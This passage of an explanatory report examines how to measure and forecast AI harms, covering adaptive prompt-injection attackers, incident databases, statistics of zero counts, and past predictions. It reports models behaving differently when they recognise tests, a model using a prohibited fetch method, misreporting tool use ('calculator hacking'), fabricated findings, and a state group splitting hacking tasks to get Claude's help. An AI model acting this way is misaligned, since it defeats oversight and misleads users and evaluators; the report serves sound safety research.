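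Another defence, Progent, uses rules outside the model to limit what an agent can do. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), standard attacks on Progent succeeded 4.2 per cent of the time and adaptive ones 2.6 per cent. That study tried only one hand-written adaptive method, but *AutoDojo*'s automated attacker also did no better against Progent than fixed attacks did. Progent reduced the agent's score for useful work, from 47.5 to 20.8 per cent in one group of tests.

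A failed adaptive attack doesn't always mean the defence is good. *RAISED* (2026) tested an automated attacker that learns from its successes, but the attacker had no successes to learn from against most of the defended models. The paper therefore claims robustness only against fixed attacks.

### Do real attackers adapt?

All these adaptive attackers were researchers, contestants or programs that researchers had built. Chen and colleagues' collection is more useful as evidence about real attackers, because it includes 32,187 pages with injections that a working browser agent came across between September 2025 and September 2026.

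Most of these attackers don't seem to have tried very hard. In their original form, the injections that Chen and colleagues tested rarely worked against any of the seven models. About a quarter of the injections in the whole collection were in a different language from the page, most often English on a non-English page. This looks more like people posting the same text everywhere than studying a target.

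However, the collection probably leaves out injections by the attackers who adapted best. Chen and colleagues found candidate pages with an automated detector and a set of suspicious text patterns, then kept the pages that a panel of AI models judged to contain an injection, so an injection that could fool these detectors was unlikely to be included.

Users who misuse a model can adapt too. If banned, they can open another account, switch to another developer's model, or run an open model themselves. In Rescorla's judgement, preventing misuse by sophisticated users isn't practical because open models are already powerful enough for many purposes.

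A developer that bans a user may recognise him if he opens a new account, but it can't see whether he uses a downloaded model instead. If banned users never come back, the developer's records look the same whether they gave up or went elsewhere. Landes had the same problem when he counted hijackings but not the attacks that might have replaced them. A fall in misuse on one developer's system is therefore weak evidence of a fall in misuse overall.

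Restricting access may also change what attackers target. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, but organisations must apply to use Mythos. An attacker who can't get past Fable's safeguards could instead try to deceive the people who approve Mythos applications.

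Anthropic already treats adaptation as part of the threat. It tests whether a model can keep a deceptive political campaign going on simulated social media while the platforms ban accounts and limit posting. A version of Opus 5 with reduced safety training had median scores of 23.5 and 26 out of 32 in the test's two scenarios, while the normal version refused to take part. Anthropic concluded that a real campaign would still need substantial human direction. The test gives some idea of how well AI could help a banned operator recover, but not of how often operators try.

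### A model that recognises a test

Misalignment doesn't always involve an opponent. Shah and colleagues define it broadly enough to include biases that a model picks up in training. For example, Anthropic's review of Opus 5's training found that the model sometimes guessed an answer and then presented it as the result of analysis. Developers can count instances of this much as they would count billing errors.

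Counting failures becomes unreliable if a model can recognise tests and behaves differently in them. As an invented example, suppose a model breaks its rules in 5 per cent of conversations it thinks are real and 0.1 per cent of those it thinks are tests. If it recognises 90 per cent of tests, the developer will measure a failure rate of (0.9 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 5), or 0.59 per cent. If the next version recognises 99 per cent of tests, the measured rate falls to about 0.15 per cent, but users still face a rate of 5 per cent.

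Some evidence suggests that recent models recognise tests. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites results from Anthropic's audits, in which an AI investigator examined the models' internal states. In 43 per cent of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32 per cent of those for Opus 5, the investigator linked a particular choice the model made to signs that it thought it was in a test. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the models' behaviour. Without that estimate, nobody can use the 43 per cent figure to correct the audit's results.

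A model may also mistake real work for a test. Anthropic caught a near-final version of Opus 5 fetching a web page by a method its instructions prohibited. The model's internal states suggested it was considering how a grader would see the fetch, although it was not in training.

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test partly resembles Brown and Cox's attacker, who knows something the defender doesn't and chooses accordingly. In both cases the defender's record comes from conditions unlike those in which harm would occur. But unlike a terrorist, who has his own aims, a model can behave differently in tests without aiming to deceive anyone. It might have learned to be more careful when a situation looks like a test.

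The developer also has far more control over a model than a government has over a terrorist. The developer can run the same situation thousands of times with small changes, look for signs of what the model represents internally, and retrain it. Anthropic's monitoring of Opus 5 in internal use found no long-running strategic deception and no deliberate underperformance on tests. This is somewhat reassuring, though it would be less so for a model that could tell when it was being observed.

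Incidents can still change a developer's estimate of this risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

### Structural harms

Structural harms have no single opponent, but people may still adapt to attempts to prevent those harms. Kurakin and colleagues mention researchers who hid instructions in their papers telling AI reviewers to be favourable. Each researcher was attacking a reviewer, but if journals rely on AI reviewers and careers depend on publication, catching one author does little to change what the others stand to gain. If hidden text were banned, some might instead write in whatever style the AI reviewers prefer.

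Shah and colleagues think structural risks often need their own remedies, including new norms or institutions that an AI developer can't create alone. In peer review, counting the authors caught breaking the rules wouldn't reveal a gradual decline in the quality of reviews, and modelling the most dangerous author wouldn't explain why so many authors break the rules. It would be more useful to ask what authors, editors and journals each gain from the present arrangement, and what they would do under a new rule.

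### What to count and what to model

Misuse, prompt injection and misalignment each include cases with and without an opponent who adapts, so you can't tell whether counting incidents works just from which of the four areas a harm falls into.

| Harm | What responds to the defence | Better guide to priorities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistakes | Nothing that seeks out gaps | Counts, restarted when the model or its use changes |
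| Injections posted everywhere | Attackers as a group, often slowly | Recent counts, with frequent updates |
| Injections aimed at one target | The attacker | Attacker model and adaptive tests |
| Misuse by casual users | Some users, who reword or give up | Counts of attempts and successes |
| Misuse by skilled, determined users | The user, who may go elsewhere | Attacker model |
| Misalignment as a habit | Nothing | Counts from tests and real use |
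| Misalignment that depends on recognising tests | The model | A model of when its behaviour changes, checked against real use |
| Structural harms | People and organisations with their own interests | Long-term trends and a model of incentives |

The company's wrong bills belong in the first row. The theft it fears belongs in the second row if the criminal sends everyone the same email, and in the third if the criminal studies this company's agent. Counting blocked emails would help with the criminal who sends everyone the same email, but not much with the one who studies the agent.

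Attackers who don't adapt now could start to as costs fall. Revising an injection for each target used to take a skilled person's time, but in Chen and colleagues' experiment, AI models did the revising. If that becomes cheap enough, a criminal who now sends one email to ten thousand companies could send each a different one and revise the ones that fail.

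## What can incident data from deployed AI systems show, and what does a count of zero mean?

The company in the running example knows how many bills it sent and can check them. Nobody has a record like that for AI in general, so anyone studying failures elsewhere must rely mostly on news reports or on what AI developers publish about their own users.

### Public databases

The AI Incident Database is a public list of harms and near-harms from AI systems in use. Anyone can submit a report, and editors review it. The list held 1,200 incidents in October 2025 and had reached incident number 1828 by mid-November 2026. Its editors call these "public incidents", meaning those that the popular or research press covered, so a failure that a company fixed quietly is unlikely to be there.

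The list also depends on where the editors look. Atherton (2026) describes in *AI Incident Roundup* noticing reports of fake videos around an election in Kosovo and then working backwards through the local news. At least 15 of the 148 incidents the database added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

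Knowing which incidents were attacks would help someone choose between relying on past incidents and relying on a model of the attacker. The database has optional fields for details such as the attacker's intent, but most entries contain only basic facts such as the date, the system and who was harmed, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026). *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that the editors also tried to collect official responses from developers and deployers but received very few.

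Researchers at the MIT AI Risk Initiative have tried to fill in some of the missing fields by using a language model to sort 1,600 of the database's incidents by cause, type of harm and severity (*How is AI harming us?*). This can't recover incidents that the press missed, and severity is hard to judge from a news story. In a pilot check for the Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts rated the severity of harm in the same ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ten incidents is a small sample, but ranking problems by the damage they did relies on ratings like these.

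The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had about 19,565 entries in early December 2026, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day, and language models pick out about 30 events a day that involve AI and harm. The monitor also includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. On 2 December these included Elon Musk warning that AI might cause human extinction. An article that appears more than four days after an event is likely to enter the list as a separate event. The total therefore measures press coverage of AI, and only loosely measures harm.

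### What developers can see

Developers have production data, the records of how people use their systems. These include failures that no journalist would write about. They also show how much people use a system, so a developer can calculate how often failures occur relative to use.

Privacy limits what developers can do with these records. Anthropic uses a system called Clio to group similar conversations (*Clio*, 2024). *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes its privacy protections. A language model leaves personal details out of its description of each conversation, and another checks each group's summary for any that remain. Clio also drops groups below a minimum size, for example 50 conversations. If 40 people were using Claude for a new kind of fraud, an analyst who relied on Clio might never see it, though other monitoring could still catch them.

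OpenAI has looked for unknown problems by using a reasoning model to detect from users' responses that something went wrong, and to diagnose it (Sheahan, 2026, *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*). This method should work well for mistakes that annoy people, but it is less likely to find mistakes that users don't notice or harmful answers that they wanted.

Agents are harder to monitor because each step may look harmless even when the whole sequence isn't. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

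Even a complete record of an agent's actions may not show the harm. If hidden instructions make the company's agent email customers' records to a thief, the developer of the underlying model may see that email among thousands of others and never learn that the recipient was a thief.

### Three ways for a count to double

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point out that a raw count of incidents mixes three things: how often the system causes harm per unit of use, how much people use it (exposure), and how likely anyone is to notice and report the harm. Roughly:

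reported incidents = exposure × harm per unit of use × share reported

If the company learns of wrong bills only when customers complain, and half of the affected customers do, its 300 recorded errors represent 600 real ones. If it records 600 the next year, its business may have doubled, its agent may have started making errors twice as often, or it may have added a complaint button that every affected customer used. The count is the same in all three cases, but only the second is a reason to worry about the agent.

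Booth (2026) reported in *Time* that, according to the AI Incident Database, AI incidents rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024. The use of AI also grew sharply in those years, after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. If use grew by more than 50 per cent a year and reporting habits stayed the same, AI became less harmful per use. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but this doesn't show whether harm per use fell, because it compares incidents with the amount of news instead of the amount of use.

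Reporting habits probably changed. Abraham and colleagues describe how a post on the AI Incident Database's blog in early 2026 called fraud using deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) "a default business model". Four days later, a *Guardian* headline cited a "study" as finding that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale. After a headline like that, reporters are likely to look for more cases, and victims may be more willing to come forward.

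### Borrowing from public health

Health agencies had a similar problem during the Covid-19 pandemic. Case counts depended on how many people took tests and how quickly laboratories reported the results, but governments couldn't wait for better data. They sorted the situation into phases and matched their measures to the phase. Abraham and colleagues propose six phases for a type of AI incident:

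- No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded an incident, which may only mean that nobody has noticed one.
- Rare occurrence: incidents appear now and then, at a very low rate for the amount of use.
- Rapid expansion and unmitigated: incidents grow faster than use, and no effective controls exist yet.
- Endemic and unmitigated: the rate has settled at a high level, and attempts to reduce it have made little difference.
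- Endemic and mitigated: incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
- Rare and mitigated: incidents are infrequent and mild because the controls work.

A harm can also move backwards, for example if a control stops working.

To assign a phase, Abraham and colleagues correct the count for late reports, divide it by an estimate of use, and adjust for media attention. They then use statistical methods to look for points where the level of risk changed. It is unclear whether estimates made this way from a list of news stories can be reliable enough to act on.

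### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars offer an unusually good test because California requires companies testing them on public roads to report collisions within ten days and mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues analyzed the 75 self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from July 2014 to February 2025, which had an average reporting delay of 170 days. They compared the incidents from January 2019 onward with California's records.

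| | AI Incident Database | California's records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most events in one month | 4 | 22 |
| Share of months with no events | 54% | 0% |
| Points where the pattern changed | 3 | 5 |

Only two of the change points coincided. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reporting raised the correlation only to 0.20, so delay was not the main reason for the mismatch.

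The phases matched in 15 per cent of months, compared with about 10 per cent expected by chance. They could not match in 46 of the paper's 85 months, because the database had no incidents in those months and California had at least one collision every month. In the other 39 months the phases matched 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance. That is slightly better than chance, but still far too weak for a regulator to tell from the database which phase the cars were in.

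Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database was roughly flat, while incidents per million miles fell. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the incidents are explained by growth in driving rather than growing danger. However, a trend in the rate this large would appear by chance about 27 per cent of the time even if nothing had changed. The database also took its incidents from press reports, so the rate would fall if reporters lost interest in minor crashes.

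Abraham and colleagues also tested what people who know the industry could learn from the same news stories. They excluded Teslas, which had human supervision, and chose three events: the first reported collision of a Waymo car in February 2016, a crash in June 2022 as its rival Cruise was expanding in California, and an accident in October 2023 after which Cruise left the market. In their view, these events matched two of the most important changes in California's figures, but the match is approximate, since the nearest changes came in December 2021 and August 2023.

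The same people had already analysed California's records, so this was not a blind test. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that the number of incidents depends mainly on miles driven. They therefore learned from the news stories when companies put more or fewer cars on the road, which is useful but doesn't show whether each car had become safer.

### Deepfakes

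Deepfakes don't have to be reported, and nobody knows how many are made. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. As a proxy for how much people used deepfake software, they counted the stars given to eight popular deepfake programs on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and gave older stars less weight. They used Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust for media attention.

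After these adjustments, the level of risk jumped in March 2022, about a year before the raw number of incidents surged in 2023, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The jump remained when Abraham and colleagues varied their model's settings, including how quickly it discounted old stars.

These checks show that the result doesn't depend on one arbitrary setting, but GitHub stars may still be a poor measure of use. A person can star a program and never run it, or make a thousand fakes on a website that has no GitHub page. California's records on self-driving cars showed how misleading the news could be, but no such records exist for deepfakes.

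The choice of phase also involved judgement. Under the six-phase rules, the period since March 2022 was "endemic and mitigated", but Abraham and colleagues chose "unmitigated" because no outside intervention had been shown to reduce the risk at a structural level. They may well be right, but that label didn't come from the incident data, and it would matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to spend more on countering deepfakes.

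### What zero can rule out

The company has recorded no thefts of customer data. How reassuring this is depends on how many chances there were for a theft.

Let *p* be the probability of a theft in any one session. If sessions are independent, the probability of no thefts in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. As *p* gets larger, a clean record becomes harder to explain as luck. Statisticians often draw the line where the clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

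(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, if nothing has gone wrong in *n* independent trials, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*. Zero events in a million sessions is therefore compatible with a rate of three in a million, which would produce 3,000 events in a billion sessions. A developer would need three billion sessions without an event to bring the limit down to one in a billion.

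If the true rate were above the limit, a record with no incidents would be surprising. The true rate could be far lower than the limit, so the limit is not an estimate of it.

The company had 600,000 sessions last year, so the upper limit on its theft rate is one per 200,000 sessions, or three thefts in a similar year. At $3 million each, thefts could cost between nothing and $9 million. Those sessions also included 300 wrong bills, so the expected number in a similar year is between about 267 and 336, at a cost of $53,000 to $67,000. The company can therefore budget for wrong bills from one year of data, but it learns very little about thefts.

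### When the rule of three fails

Even this wide range is too optimistic if the sessions aren't independent. Suppose a developer's million clean sessions come from 1,000 businesses, and each business's settings either expose it to a certain failure or don't. After the first few sessions at one business, further sessions there add almost no information. The developer has in effect observed 1,000 trials, so up to three businesses in 1,000 could be exposed. If the next business to sign up is exposed, it could have the failure every day.

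The rule also assumes that monitoring would have caught any event. If it catches only one theft in ten, the limit rises from 3/*n* to 30/*n*, and the company's three possible thefts become 30. The share caught is usually unknown, because missed events aren't in the records. The self-driving comparison is valuable partly because it shows missed events, which is rarely possible. The AI Incident Database had no incidents in more than half of the months, but California recorded collisions in all of them.

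Replacing the model sets *n* back towards zero, just as it restarts the count of billing errors. Clean sessions with the old model are still evidence about the parts that haven't changed, such as the rules about which records the agent can open.

A count of zero is least informative when no attacker has tried yet, because a session in which nobody attacks the agent doesn't test its defences. If ten attacks had been tried and failed, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 26 per cent. If none had been tried, *n* would be zero, and the record would put no limit on that chance.

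The company could count years instead of sessions, since it fears that a criminal will turn up at some point in the year. But one year without a theft is a single trial, compatible with any annual probability up to 95 per cent. The engineers' estimate of 2 per cent might be right, but the clean year is almost no evidence for it. Red-teaming provides real trials of the defence more quickly, though it doesn't show how often criminals will try.

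### Forecasting failures that haven't happened

When a test finds no harmful answers, a developer can learn more by measuring how close each answer came to being harmful. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, describes a way to do this. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a request that a model refuses once might get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a request produces a particular behaviour the request's elicitation probability.

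Most requests have a tiny elicitation probability, and much of the danger comes from the few with the largest. The method measures the probability for every request in a small test, takes the ten highest, and extends their pattern to a larger number of requests. If *Q*(*n*) is the level that only one request in *n* exceeds, the pattern is:

ln(1/*Q*(*n*)) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

*C* and *k* are constants that the ten highest results determine. Each time *n* grows tenfold, ln(1/*Q*) shrinks by the same proportion. In this invented example it shrinks by a third:

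| Number of requests | Elicitation probability that one request in this many exceeds |
| --- | --- |
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |

A developer who sent each of the 1,000 test requests once would almost certainly see no harmful answers. According to the forecast, 100,000 requests would probably include one with a 1 in 60 chance of producing a harmful answer. The method resembles Clauset and Woodard's use of smaller terrorist attacks to estimate the chance of a very large one, but Jones and colleagues could check their forecasts by generating more requests.

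They tested the forecasting method on requests for help making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, generating 100,000 requests for each. To save computing power, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful reply, which they could calculate without sampling the model thousands of times. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest such probability among 90,000 requests, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time.

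Across all test sizes, the results were worse, with an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. For safety, a forecast that is too high is better than one that is too low. The method's forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

Checking for one specific reply can also miss others that give the same instructions in different words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled full replies and looked for a keyword specific to each substance. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether at least one request would work more than half the time.

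Many small probabilities can also add up, even if no single request is dangerous. If 500,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is over 99 per cent.

The method has important limits for forecasting attacks. Jones and colleagues extended their forecasts by at most a factor of 1,000, while developers handle billions of requests. They also drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source, and assumed that attackers don't adapt. An attacker who learns from each refusal sends requests unlike those in the test, and the curve doesn't cover them.

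*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies similar mathematics to 309 harmful questions, each worded in 25 ways. The researchers used a random 30 per cent of the 7,725 versions to forecast the risk from the rest. Nearly every question would have had versions in both groups, so they were forecasting the risk from new wordings of familiar questions, and forecasting it for new questions would be harder.

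### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Before releasing a new model, developers can also use production data to predict how often it will misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this. Researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another AI model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about having used a tool. The share of bad replies is the forecast, which the researchers compare with the observed rate after release.

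The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The forecast correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common. OpenAI's usual test, a collection of prompts that had caused trouble before, was correct in seven of them.

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared their method with a much simpler forecast, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Their method was better for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and no better on average. Rates changed substantially for 11 kinds, and their method was better for eight of those. Assuming no change also scored well in the case of the conflict-warning system that Brown and Cox criticized, but here the more complicated method did help predict the changes.

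The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute the error to differences between their simulation and the real ChatGPT, and calculate that without these differences no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. They suspect that the main cause was the software that generated the replies, which they have since changed.

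Replaying real conversations also reduces the problem of models that recognise tests. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations came from a test, it flagged 5.1 per cent of the simulated conversations, 5.4 per cent of the real ones and at least 98.9 per cent of those from conventional tests. A model that behaves well only in tests would therefore have much less evidence that it was being tested.

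Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, discuss whether public conversations could replace them. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a set of conversations that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. That is accurate enough to distinguish common problems from rare ones, at least for chatbots made by the company whose users supplied the conversations.

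The sample leaves out some of the people a safety team might worry about most. OpenAI included only users who let it use their data. Williams and colleagues also excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and software that connects directly to the model. Someone planning a crime could easily use one of these instead.

Rare failures can also go undetected. Before examining GPT-5.4's real conversations, the researchers predicted that they would find no new kind of misbehaviour at a rate of about 0.003 per cent (three in 100,000) or more, and they found none. A rate just below that would still allow nearly 30,000 cases in a billion conversations. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in a simulation of one million conversations.

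Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more conversations that are likely to go wrong and correcting for this afterwards. This would help with rare failures that old conversations can trigger, but not with failures that depend on a new model's added capabilities, because users would not yet have asked for them and attackers' old messages show only what they tried against the old model.

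## Which AI harms were predicted before they happened, and which were not?

Some harms can't be found in past conversations, so someone has to think of them. People have published lists of possible AI harms for years, and enough of those harms have now happened, or failed to happen, that we can check the lists against events.

A harm counts as predicted here if a source dated before the first documented case described how it could happen. A general warning that AI is dangerous isn't enough, but the source doesn't have to name the year or the victim.

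| Harm | Route described | First documented case | Scale so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection against AI agents | February 2023 | 2025 | Tens of thousands of web pages, some thefts |
| Espionage carried out mostly by AI | 2018 in outline, February 2024 in detail | September 2025 | Several campaigns, most with dozens of targets |
| Chatbots encouraging self-harm | October 2020 | March 2023 | Unknown |
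| Chatbots feeding delusions | 1976 in outline, August 2023 in detail | December 2021 | Unknown |
| Sexualised deepfakes | No well-known early warning | December 2017 | Millions of images |
| A deepfake that decides an election | 2018 | None shown | Many fakes, little measurable effect |
| A biological attack with AI's help | By 2023 | None known | None known |

This rule favours people who write long lists. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) analysed a version of the MIT Risk Repository, which collects risks from academic and industry frameworks, that had 967 entries. Almost anything that goes wrong will resemble one of them. So how high a harm ranked before it happened also matters, as does the number of highly ranked harms that never happened.

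The rule also puts incident counts at a disadvantage, because they can never predict the first case of a harm. A fairer test is whether early incidents showed which harms would grow.

### Prompt injection

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., February 2023) described how attackers could use it against AI assistants through web pages and emails. The paper listed data theft among the likely results and demonstrated the method on Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

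Real cases took longer to appear. The scientific papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers came to light in 2025, and Chen and colleagues' collection of web pages begins that September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a more serious case, in which a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously broken into hotel booking systems planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system. The system revealed its passwords, including the keys for the company's paid access to several developers' models.

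The criminal then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, using the same method with small changes for each. He wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but didn't get it.

Greshake and colleagues correctly predicted the attack route more than two years early. It was harder to foresee what attackers would steal. The criminal in the running example wants customer records to sell. A stolen AI key can also be sold, but it lets the thief run his next attack at the victim's expense and under the victim's name. An engineer who protected only the customer database would have left the keys exposed.

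### Espionage

Brundage, Avin and colleagues warned in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that AI would let attackers automate work that had required skilled people. Their warning was only general because the language models that would do this work did not exist yet. In February 2024, Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois showed that agents running on GPT-4 could break into deliberately insecure websites without human help.

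Nineteen months later, in mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to break into real organisations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

The operators chose the targets. They told Claude they worked for a security firm testing its clients' defences, and their software split each attack into small tasks that looked innocent on their own. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results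 and approving the break-in.

The campaign was less automated than some forecasters had expected. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims.

Ten months after that report, Anthropic said that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted the same way of working. These are some of the operations it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026:

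| Attackers | Targets | What AI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Russian spies | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Ran phishing and rebuilt malware whenever security software detected it |
| Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Searched security products for unknown flaws around the clock |
| Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters gang | About 200 customers of one software company | Nearly all the work of the theft |
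| One French-speaking activist | European parties, media and think tanks | Helped to find a new way into websites and managed the attacks |

The Russian group's agents are an adaptive adversary because they tested the malware against security products and kept changing it until no product raised an alarm.

People who modelled attackers predicted this harm well, but the first incident was also informative. A security team that read Anthropic's account in November 2025 had only one case to learn from, but could see in it the methods that much less skilled attackers would be using by the following summer. In this instance, details of how the attack worked were more useful than a count of past attacks.

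The numbers are harder to use. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for misuse related to hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, but that total depends on how hard the company looked. Anthropic can't see attacks that use other developers' models, so the September 2025 campaign, the first anyone reported, may not have been the first to occur.

### Chatbots and people in distress

There were early warnings of this harm too. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, wrote in 1976 that brief contact with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". In October 2020 the health company Nabla tested GPT-3 as a medical assistant, and the model told a pretend patient that he should kill himself.

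In August 2023 the psychiatrist Søren Østergaard asked whether chatbots would cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. His warning came after the first case but well before the many reports of 2025. In December 2021 a man had entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow after a chatbot encouraged his plan to kill the Queen, and his case was already before a British court when Østergaard wrote. A Belgian newspaper had also reported in March 2023 that a man killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot.

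The scale of the harm is hard to estimate. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that in a given week about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users (560,000 people) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent (1.2 million) had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. Many of these people would have been ill anyway, and ChatGPT may have helped some of them, so neither figure measures how many people it harmed.

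Security engineers had little reason to put mental-health harms to chatbot users near the top of a threat model, because no attacker is involved. The user is lonely or ill, the model is agreeable, and no single reply may look dangerous. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) includes mental-health harms among those that traditional safety science did not anticipate.

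Counting incidents did not do much better, because mostly relatives and doctors see this harm. Wei and Heim note that some developers have no channel for users to report harm, and that existing forms don't always ask what the harm was. They contrast this with US pesticide monitoring, which collects reports from poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and farm workers.

### Two forecasts about deepfakes

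In December 2017 the news site Motherboard reported that a Reddit user was putting actresses' faces into pornographic videos. Experts had worried about forged video before then, mainly as propaganda. In 2018 the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron warned that a well-timed fake could change the result of an election, and also described the pornography, which people were already making.

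Political harms got most of the attention. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum published a survey in which experts ranked misinformation and disinformation, including AI-generated material, as the most severe global risk over the next two years.

Fakes did appear in elections. Two days before Slovakia voted in September 2023, a party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote in a forged recording, and his party lost. The recording may have changed the result, but there is no good evidence that it did. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton examined 78 uses of AI in the 2024 elections. Half involved no intent to deceive, and Kapoor and Narayanan thought the deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI.

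Sexualised deepfakes grew enormously. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days around New Year 2026. The estimate comes from a sample, and some of the images may not show real people who objected, but even a small fraction of three million would be a lot of abuse.

As early as 2019, the company Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96 per cent of them pornographic. People had also been making fake nude pictures with ordinary photo-editing software for decades. A forecaster would have done better by looking at how people already used doctored pictures than by imagining what a hostile government might do with them.

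By 2019 pornographic fakes were common, while political ones were still mostly hypothetical. But the 96 per cent figure counts videos without weighing their harm, so spending should not necessarily have followed the same split. One fake that started a war would do more harm than thousands of others.

### What was on the lists

Rao and colleagues tested more systematically whether expert lists match recorded harms. They began with Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Each model can have a model card, a page that describes what the model does and what might go wrong. In July 2024 the site had 461,181 cards, of which 64,116 had a section on risks. About 85 per cent of those sections contained nothing of substance, usually because the developer had left the template blank.

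A language model extracted 37,401 mentions of risks, including repeats, from the rest. Rao and colleagues then used the model to sort these mentions into seven categories, along with the MIT repository's 967 risks and the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of January 2025. For entries that people had already sorted by hand, the model's categories matched theirs 83 per cent of the time.

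| Category | Share of developers' risks | Share of researchers' risks | Share of recorded incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

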